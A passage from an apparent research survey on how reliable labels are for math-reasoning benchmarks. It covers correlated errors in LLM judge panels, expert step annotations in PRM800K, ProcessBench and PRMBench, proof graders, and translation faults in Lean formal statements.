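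Wrong labels could therefore account for much of the correlation that Kohli found on RewardBench. They account for less of the shortfall in accuracy, because the majority vote in this example would score about 97%, while Kohli's panel scored 92.7%.

### Weighting the votes

Kohli tested several alternatives to majority voting that might recover some of the accuracy lost when judges share errors. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below majority voting, because it treats agreement on a wrong answer as evidence that the answer is right. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

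Weights based on the correlations between judges were less stable. They raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

A newer method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), did considerably better on other data. It assumes that each judge's score reflects the quality of a response plus biases that several judges share, such as favoring long answers. It uses only the scores to separate the judges' common variation into factors, then treats one factor as quality and discounts the others. One factor it discounted in a set of peer reviews had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

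Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets where judges gave ratings, one version had the smallest errors every time, up to 26.8% below those of a majority vote. On the six where judges chose categories or preferences, the other version beat every older method on five. The largest gain was on a set of summaries, where its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best older method. The choice of version matters, because the one that did best on ratings scored 54.3% on one preference dataset, below the 62.6% of a majority vote.

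The effective number of votes applies to a plain average. Unequal weights can sometimes cancel a shared bias completely, so Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of judges worth about two, and that CARE faces the same limit. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus a bias and another's is quality plus twice that bias. The formula counts them as one vote because their errors are perfectly correlated, but doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives quality exactly.

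CARE requires judges to share a bias to different degrees, and it must distinguish that bias from quality. It normally treats the strongest factor the judges share as quality. A preference for longer responses recurs across thousands of responses and shows up as a separate factor, but a misreading of one mathematical problem leaves no such pattern. If every judge divides by the empty seats in the seating problem, their high scores for the answer 1/3 look like agreement about quality. None of the 12 datasets is mathematical, so how CARE would handle such cases is unknown. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the strongest factor may not be quality. In mathematics, a benchmark builder could use solutions with checked answers instead.

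Another of their tests is closer to answer checking. They gave judges a reference answer and a response with no content, such as a semicolon or the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these responses, depending on the wording. CARE accepted none in two of the six cases and 37% to 50% in the other four. The test measures only false accepts, so a method that rejected everything would score zero. The result would be more convincing alongside the share of correct answers rejected.

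### Which models err together

A panel might do better if its members were chosen to differ. Kim and colleagues studied correlated errors in the recorded answers of more than 350 models, looking for the features that make models alike. On the HELM leaderboard, whose questions have four options, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

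Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing an architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to agree on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 60% for two average models.

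The questions may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Accurate models miss mainly questions with a tempting wrong option, and when the answer key is wrong, their matching correct answers count as shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for the first problem on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond by comparing each pair of models with the other models' answers to the same question. If nearly every model that fails picks the same wrong answer, two models that pick it need not be especially alike. This correction is useful for studying models, but the uncorrected rate is more relevant for estimating how many wrong labels a panel will produce.

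*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the similarity between models with a variant of Cohen's kappa that adjusts for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to their peers from other developers, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

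Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Keeping the judge out of the pool of generators therefore removes only part of the bias.

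### Mixing model families

These results suggest drawing judges from different families, but the benefit is small. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and only 0.047 higher within a family. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.603. Kohli formed a panel from the best judge in each of the seven families. It was worth 1.93 votes, less than the 2.09 of an average set of seven judges from the same nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. On RewardBench the gap between within-family and cross-family correlations was larger, at 0.109.

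Gorbett and colleagues examined the same question with 15 open models from five families. To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, the correlation was also higher within families (0.42) than across them (0.35), but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

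The joint-error formula from the first section splits shared errors into chance overlap and an excess from correlation. A lower correlation helped so little because it reduces only the excess. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rates of the cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those two families out, the chance overlap for the first kind of probe was about the same within families (4.9%) as across them (5.1%), while the excess was 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them. Mixing families therefore reduced the excess, which was about half of the total, by about a fifth.

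The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing judges would gain more by measuring how much their errors overlap than by selecting them by company. These figures come from probes, so they are indirect evidence about judges that write out a verdict, but Kohli's results for written verdicts are similar.

Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about half if the errors were independent. The tasks involved essays, dialogues and similar material, and some of the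 overlap may come from unwritten rating conventions that the human raters followed. At least one of the decision models is also a fine-tuned Qwen language model, so the two types of judge differ less than their outputs suggest.

### A claim and its opposite

Measuring shared errors normally requires correct answers, which a builder may not have. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some shared errors without labels. They showed each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made an error, whichever claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

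Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the test detects six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Their verdicts are then consistent and look the same as those of two models that answered correctly, so the test misses these errors. The number of pairs in which both models accept both claims is therefore a minimum for their shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't raise this minimum, because swapping which claim is true would turn correct agreement into shared error without changing any verdict.

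With written verdicts, the test at first seemed to catch 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. But the models tended strongly to answer yes, which made them accept both claims. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the test caught 78% of shared errors on short factual statements, including comparisons of numbers, and 30% to 45% on the other three datasets. On those three, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the test could guarantee only 2% to 11%.

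The test is weakest for the careful judges that a benchmark builder would most like to use, because they seldom contradict themselves. If two judges both wrongly divide by the number of empty seats, each will accept "the share is 1/3" and reject "the share is not 1/3" every time, so the test misses their shared error.

Disagreement between judges can also serve as a warning, because two judges who disagree can't both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) checked every possible answer key for 25 chatbot comparisons and found none under which both graders were at least 50% accurate on every type of label. The method can't identify which grader was at fault, and Corrada-Emmanuel states that logical consistency cannot show that judges who agree are correct.

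In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, stronger probes trained on claims whose truth was known were good at picking out the false claims that two models' weaker probes had both accepted. If labels are available for training or selecting a judge, adding one better judge may therefore be more useful than adding several of the same quality as the existing ones.

### Panels on mathematical problems

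There is little direct evidence on panels that grade mathematics. Kohli's RewardBench sample includes mathematics, but the published figures pool it with the other categories. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless cite the two-vote result in their survey of checkers for reasoning. The result is a reasonable warning, but the size of the effect for mathematical solutions has yet to be measured.

More is known about models that answer problems than about models that grade solutions. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family and tested whether the share giving the most common answer predicted whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. It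 was higher on AIME in all six conditions. This fits the earlier arithmetic on majority answers, in which agreement is stronger evidence of a right answer when wrong answers can be spread over many values.

Even on AIME the link was moderate. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. These models are well behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date. In a smaller check, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so adding a model from a second company doesn't remove the problem.

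Wrong answers to geometry problems also coincide. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) had one model answer each problem in four formats, including program code and written reasoning. When two formats were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 34% to 40% of the time, depending on model size. All four gave the same wrong answer on 2.5% to 4.9% of problems. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of pairs that were already wrong and the second is a share of all problems. A benchmark that used unanimous answers as its reference would include every error that all four formats shared.

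Using different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model count as 1.1 independent votes, and 30 from different models count as 1.65. Removing the 5.5% of questions with possible mistakes in the answer key made little difference.

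Majority voting can discard many correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The pattern is similar on hard mathematics, where *AceMath* found that correct solutions were outvoted on 16.3% of olympiad problems.

Judges that grade solutions have a further problem that independence wouldn't solve. Condorcet's theorem requires each judge to be right more often than wrong, but judges are mostly wrong on some kinds of solution. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of the wrong solutions written by a strong model. If nine independent judges each caught 17%, a majority would catch about 1%, because voting amplifies the judges' usual verdict, which here is to accept the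 solution.

A stricter rule can help in that case. Suppose again that a generator solves 60% of problems, and that each judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and catches 17% of wrong ones. The table shows how many of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

| Rule for accepting a solution | Accepted solutions that are wrong | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 37% | 95% |
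| Most of nine independent judges accept | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| All nine independent judges accept | 17% | 63% |
| All nine accept, but they share every error | 37% | 95% |

Requiring all nine judges to accept a solution cuts the share of wrong "better" responses by more than half if the judges err independently, but has no effect if they always err together. Real panels fall between these cases. The rule also rejects some correct solutions. A benchmark builder can usually do without them, but rejected solutions shouldn't automatically be used as "worse" responses.

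A benchmark builder can measure how far a panel's judges share errors by running them on solutions whose final answers a program has checked, and counting how often several judges accept the same wrong solution. Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items. Those judges erred on about a third of the items, so each made roughly 100 errors on 300 items. Judges that err on 5% of mathematical solutions would make only about 15 errors on 300, so measuring how far their errors overlap would take a larger sample or harder problems.

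## Solution steps and whole proofs: labels where the final answer is not enough

Two mistakes in a solution can cancel out and leave the right answer, so a label based on that answer can favour a bad argument. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Chinese contest. A station has four passwords, A, B, C and D, and each week it picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. The task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7, given that it used A in week 1.

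If Pₙ is the probability of A in week n, then P₁ = 1 and Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − Pₙ)/3, which leads to the formula

Pₙ = 1/4 − (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ.

The model mistakenly wrote a plus sign after the 1/4. It then evaluated (−1/3)⁷ as 1/2187 instead of −1/2187. The table compares this solution with a hypothetical one that contains only the second mistake.

| Sign after the 1/4 | Value used for (−1/3)⁷ | Answer | Answer checker |
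|---|---|---|---|
| Minus (right) | −1/2187 (right) | 61/243 | Accepts |
| Minus (right) | 1/2187 (wrong) | 121/486 | Rejects |
| Plus (wrong) | 1/2187 (wrong) | 61/243 | Accepts |

A builder who paired the last two solutions would label the one with two mistakes as better.

The model's full solution was sounder than this extract. It had already worked out the seven probabilities one by one and correctly reached 61/243, and it used the faulty formula only as a second check. Guo and colleagues still counted its reasoning as wrong. In another of their examples, a solution to a geometry problem reaches the right answer, 3, without a valid derivation. It arrives at 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is greater than 5, and declares that this equals 3, which is true only if x is 0.

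### How often right answers come with wrong reasoning

Guo and colleagues collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience judged the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people. The results below cover the 146 problems that have a final answer and combine the two models' solutions.

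| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training set | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (50%) |

Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. In their table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, so they seem to have reversed the figure.

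About a third of the flawed solutions relied on guessing. One problem asks for the largest possible root of a certain polynomial with five real roots. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal and found the correct maximum, 4, without proving that no other combination of roots allows a larger one. An examiner would deduct marks for the missing proof.

Solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the first wrong step in solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Missing justifications counted as errors here too.

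A stricter definition of an error gives much lower figures. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. They marked a step as wrong only if it contained a false claim, and accepted plausible but unproved claims. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In eight of these, the model repaired or abandoned the faulty line. Seven errors concerned side remarks, and seven were slips too small to affect the answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with right answers, lacked a valid argument. One answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down", which is also correct for the frequency.

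The range from 1% to 50% therefore reflects the definition as well as the models and problems. "Contains an error", "leaves something unproved" and "fails to support its conclusion" are three different labels, and the password solution would get different verdicts under the first and the last. A benchmark builder has to choose one before collecting annotations.

### Human marks on each step: PRM800K

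PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's incorrect mathematics solutions, contains natural errors that a version of GPT-4 made while trying to solve MATH problems. People then marked each step as right, neutral or wrong. DeepSeekMath (2024) puts the share of wrong annotations at about 20%. The effect on whole solutions depends on what that figure counts. If one step label in five were wrong at random, only about 11% of ten-step solutions would have every label right.

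The PRM800K labels are still good enough to train on. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on them scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while five other open reward models scored between 26.6 and 42.1. The best of those five was built from the same family of mathematics models, so a stronger base model is unlikely to explain the gap.

Earlier human labels also needed cleaning. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems, and two people labelled each solution in a 20% subset. The researchers then dropped ambiguous problems and annotators who often disagreed with others, which removed about 20% of the data.

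Developers often avoid this work by estimating step labels from final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which a model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step is labeled correct if any completion reaches the right answer. This rule can mislabel a wrong step because a later mistake may cancel the error or the model may fix it. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the step has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. Reward models trained on such labels were significantly worse at locating errors than one trained on human labels.

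### Experts marking the first error: ProcessBench

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, and its errors also occurred naturally. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is hard to define once they build on a mistake. They worked with reference solutions because even these annotators hesitated over olympiad problems without them.

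Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more marked it until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions.

| Source of the problems | Solutions judged correct | Solutions judged to have an error |
|---|---|---|
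| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Agreement is lower in the second column partly because experts had to agree on which step was wrong as well as on whether there was an error. Yeadon and colleagues measured these two judgments separately in a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% to within one step. They disagreed most about whether to count exploratory reasoning as an error. Preference labels require only a judgment about whether there is an error, so they should be more reliable than labels that identify the faulty step.

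The discarded solutions make the Omni-MATH figure of 51.8% less certain. If experts could not agree on labels for 30% of the solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step could be anywhere from 36% to 66%. ProcessBench is also probably easier than an unfiltered set would be, because experts disagree most about subtle errors. Researchers still use it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, reports very low scores on it for a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels.

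### Errors inserted to order: PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) started from solutions in which PRM800K's annotators had marked every step as correct. GPT-4o rewrote them to include errors of a chosen kind, such as circular reasoning, a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. GPT-4o thus supplied both the errors and most of the labels, and any mistakes that the original annotators missed carry over into the set.

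Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent checked a tenth of the set. They judged that more than 92% of the rewritten solutions were plausible, were wrong and had the intended type of error. If the rest is similar, up to about 500 problems have a faulty modification. In a separate test, three volunteers tried to find the errors themselves and scored 83.8. Faulty labels may account for some of the 16 points they lost. Neither check measures agreement between people, because the first gives only a pass rate and the volunteers in the second each worked on different problems.

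One of PRMBench's published examples labels correct steps as wrong. The original solution reduces a product of cosines to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o added steps that use the formula for the sum of two sines, and the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false statement is in step 12, which replaces sin(π/4) · cos(π/8) with √2/2. A reward model that accepts steps 9 to 11 is marked down even though those steps are correct. The last step, which is labelled correct, includes the remark "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which a model would be unlikely to write if it hadn't noticed its mistake.

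Inserted errors can therefore differ from natural ones, even if the volunteers found them plausible. Still, PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, ranks models similarly to ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. Eight models appear in the main results of both, and the rank correlation between their two scores is about 0.86. The gaps between models can be very different, though. OpenAI's o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 2 points on PRMBench and by 26 on ProcessBench. The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas, which may account for part of this difference.

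Song and colleagues also compared seven reward models' PRMBench scores with how well the models picked the best of eight solutions, and found no relationship. They concluded that the models choose right answers while overlooking wrong steps. That is plausible, but the models differed so little at choosing solutions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that chance could have changed their ranking.

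### Judges of reasoning who can see the answer

Language models could label reasoning more cheaply than experts, and benchmark builders often give them the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this by having eight judges read each physics solution with and without the answer. Having the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions and the share of clean solutions they recognised) from 63.7% to 79.6%.

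Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, they caught 8 points fewer, which could be chance. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged only wrong answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, higher than the judges' average, but it would miss all 24.

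A wrong reference answer can hide an error that a judge would otherwise find. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges solutions with wrong answers and told them that the wrong answers were known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they saw no reference answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had located the first error exactly without a reference answer, it accepted the solution when given the wrong one. This can also happen by accident, since 16 of the 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer. Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by having a program compare the answers and a judge assess the reasoning without seeing the reference.

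The labels in this experiment may miss some errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated the errors in all of them. One of the models, GPT-5.5, had written a third of the solutions, so it may have overlooked the same errors both when writing those solutions and when reviewing them. The lead author settled the disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 crucial cases.

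Checking one step at a time can make a judge stricter. Guo and colleagues' ParaStepVerifier has a judge assess each step of a solution separately against a list of common errors. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. QwQ-32B's score rose from 52.9% to 74.3%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 75.9% to 83.4%. These gains are hard to interpret because so many of the solutions were flawed. The published scores appear to imply that all 62 solutions to IMO problems contained errors. If so, a judge that rejected everything would score at least 73% overall, barely below QwQ-32B's improved score.

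### From a grade out of seven to a preference pair

When a problem asks for a proof, there is no final answer to compare, so the whole argument needs a grade. Researchers mostly use the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, with a rubric that lists what earns marks on a particular problem, such as which lemma counts as real progress. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model apply the rubric to proofs for its 100 combinatorics problems, using only four grades: 0 for no progress, 1 for a little, 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a complete one.

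Half of these problems also require an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program can check. If the object fails the check, the proof loses marks even if the judge graded it highly. Zhang and colleagues introduced this rule after finding that such proofs often claimed an object existed without properly constructing it. The program catches some of the judge's false accepts, but only on problems that require a construction.

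A benchmark builder can turn grades into preference pairs by taking two proofs of the same statement and labeling the one with the higher grade as better. Grades of 7 and 2 give a pair with one correct proof. Grades of 6 and 1 also give a clear preference, but neither proof is complete, so the builder should leave that pair out of a benchmark meant to test correctness.

Preference labels based on small grade differences are unreliable. Suppose each grade has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in the difference between two grades then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If one proof deserves one point more than the other, the grades will rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With a true difference of three points, this falls to under 2%. Requiring a wide gap makes the labels more reliable but removes the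 near-misses that are hardest to judge.

### Proof graders against human experts

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares model verdicts with those of human experts on three sets of model-written olympiad proofs: IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. The first two have grades from 0 to 7, and the paper counts only a 7 as correct. ProofArena's labels were already yes or no. The model judges saw neither a rubric nor a reference solution.

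Of the six models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy, 87.7%, and Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, had the lowest, 76.6%. The others were GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5-122B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the large ones, but rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate. Judges sometimes repeated a faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing step themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

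Naik and colleagues also ran each judge three times on every proof and measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which all three verdicts matched. The small models scored up to 25 points lower. A consistent judge can still be wrong, as Qwen 3 8B's stable position bias showed, but self-consistency indicates how much a label depends on chance in a single run.

Prompt choice mattered more than model choice. Judges rejected many correct proofs when the prompt told them to check every step strictly, which lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues therefore had a coding agent search for a better combination. The agent chose 12 calls to the same model, of which five use a general grading prompt and seven check for particular faults, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

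On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times helped less. Kohli's panels gained almost nothing from rewording a prompt, but the prompts here give the model different tasks, so its mistakes overlap less between calls.

The result doesn't quite support the conclusion that frontier models are unnecessary. The small models had 12 calls per proof, while the large ones had one. Even with the combined prompts, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. Naik and colleagues describe the 14% as "well below" the 5%, apparently by mistake. GPT-OSS-120B also rejected 14% of the correct proofs. If only a fifth of a generator's proofs are correct, 39% of the proofs this judge accepts would be flawed. If the judge accepted only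 5% of flawed proofs and had the same false-reject rate, that share would be 19%.

All these figures use the human grade as the correct answer. When Naik and colleagues also counted a 6 as correct, the results of most models shifted, so part of a judge's measured error depends on where the line between a gap and a minor flaw falls. Human graders have to draw the same line. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), evaluators sorted model solutions to IMO shortlist problems into correct, partially correct and incorrect. Their team lead reviewed the verdicts, and the team discussed borderline cases separately. Labels settled by discussion don't show how far apart the graders were. The experts behind ProcessBench worked independently, and on olympiad problems the first three agreed at once on only about half of the flawed solutions they eventually kept.

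### Two auditors, one set of certified arguments

Another approach is to rewrite a solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification, and have judges certify the chain only if they accept every step. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with open models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*. Its strongest version certified 105 answers to GPQA science questions, and 87.6% of them matched the answer key.

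They then asked other models to audit the certified chains without seeing the key. The table shows the agreement between pairs of auditors, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa.

| Auditors | Chains audited by both | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT model and a Claude model | 57 | 0.573 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B | 105 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b | 105 | −0.005 |

The open models' agreement looks better before it is corrected for chance. Each model accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the chains, and two auditors with those rates would agree about 84% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. The GPT and Claude models agreed on only 81% of their chains, but they rejected many more, and 14 of those rejections were the same. If two open auditors reject about 12 and 6 of the 105 chains, a kappa near zero means that they share only about one rejection. The set of bad arguments removed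 would therefore be mostly different depending on which of the two was used.

Two of the open auditors were also checking their own work. Qwen3-14B had written the original answers and certified the chains as judge, and gpt-oss-20b had rewritten the answers as steps. Their high acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

The GPT auditor checked all 105 chains and rejected 34, 20 for an unsupported step and 14 for an incorrect one. The final answer matched the key in 25 of the 34. Some of these may be right answers with wrong reasoning, but the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain, so an apparent gap could come from the shortening. Neither a person nor a formal proof checker verified the arguments, so the agreement figures can't show which auditor was right.

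## Lean: labels from a formal proof checker

A program can check a formal proof mechanically, whereas judges can disagree about whether a written step is justified. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

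The answer to the seating problem becomes one line:

`theorem seats : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4`

With the symbol ℚ, Lean treats the numbers as fractions. This statement has a short proof, and the same statement with 1/3 in place of 1/4 has none. If a translator leaves out ℚ, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so 16/64 and 1/4 both become 0. The statement is still provable, because it reduces to 0 = 0. But 1/3 also becomes 0, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer too.

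A translator could also misread the problem and write 16/(64 − 16) = 1/3, using fractions. That equation is true, but it answers a different question. In both cases the proof is valid but the label is wrong, because the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, not the original problem.

Failure to find a proof establishes even less, because the answer may be wrong, the translation into Lean may be faulty, or the search may have stopped too early. To label a solution wrong, a benchmark builder needs a proof that its answer is false or that a different answer is the only correct one.

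### Empty and impossible statements

Researchers test proof-writing models on collections of formal statements, many of which contain translation errors. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five such benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically proven, meaning that the program found a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an axiom (a claim the file declares true without proof).

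Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks and counted each version separately. Most findings are only warnings, such as a division where the program could not rule out that the divisor was zero. Half of the proven findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. The checks also miss any statement that is sound in itself but differs from the original problem.

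One CombiBench problem, about an infinite word that repeats every N letters and no sooner, had an empty formal statement. The translation stated the condition as "no number below N is a period", without excluding 0. Shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is always a period and the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics. CombiBench's builders have since fixed the statement.

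Other translations leave out part of the problem. A miniF2F problem defines a new operation, a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and asks for 2 * 6. One translation asks only for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Both empty and simplified statements raise a prover's score.

Some formal statements are impossible to prove. In one FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The statement to prove is that N contains all of M. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, where b = 1 puts the number 2 in N. But subtraction on Lean's whole numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0 and b = 1 gives 5. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, so the formal statement is false.

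Statements that are impossible to prove lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and retested two provers that had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet instead lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a benchmark's total score, but not in the labels for individual solutions. An empty or weakened statement can lead to a false accept, while an impossible one leaves a correct answer without a proof.

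People also make these mistakes. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check human-written statements and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% in ProofNet. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of miniF2F statements. The miniF2F figures probably differ because the reviewers used different versions of the benchmark and different definitions of an error.

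The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could make a proof appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### JURY-RL: a vote, a translation and a proof

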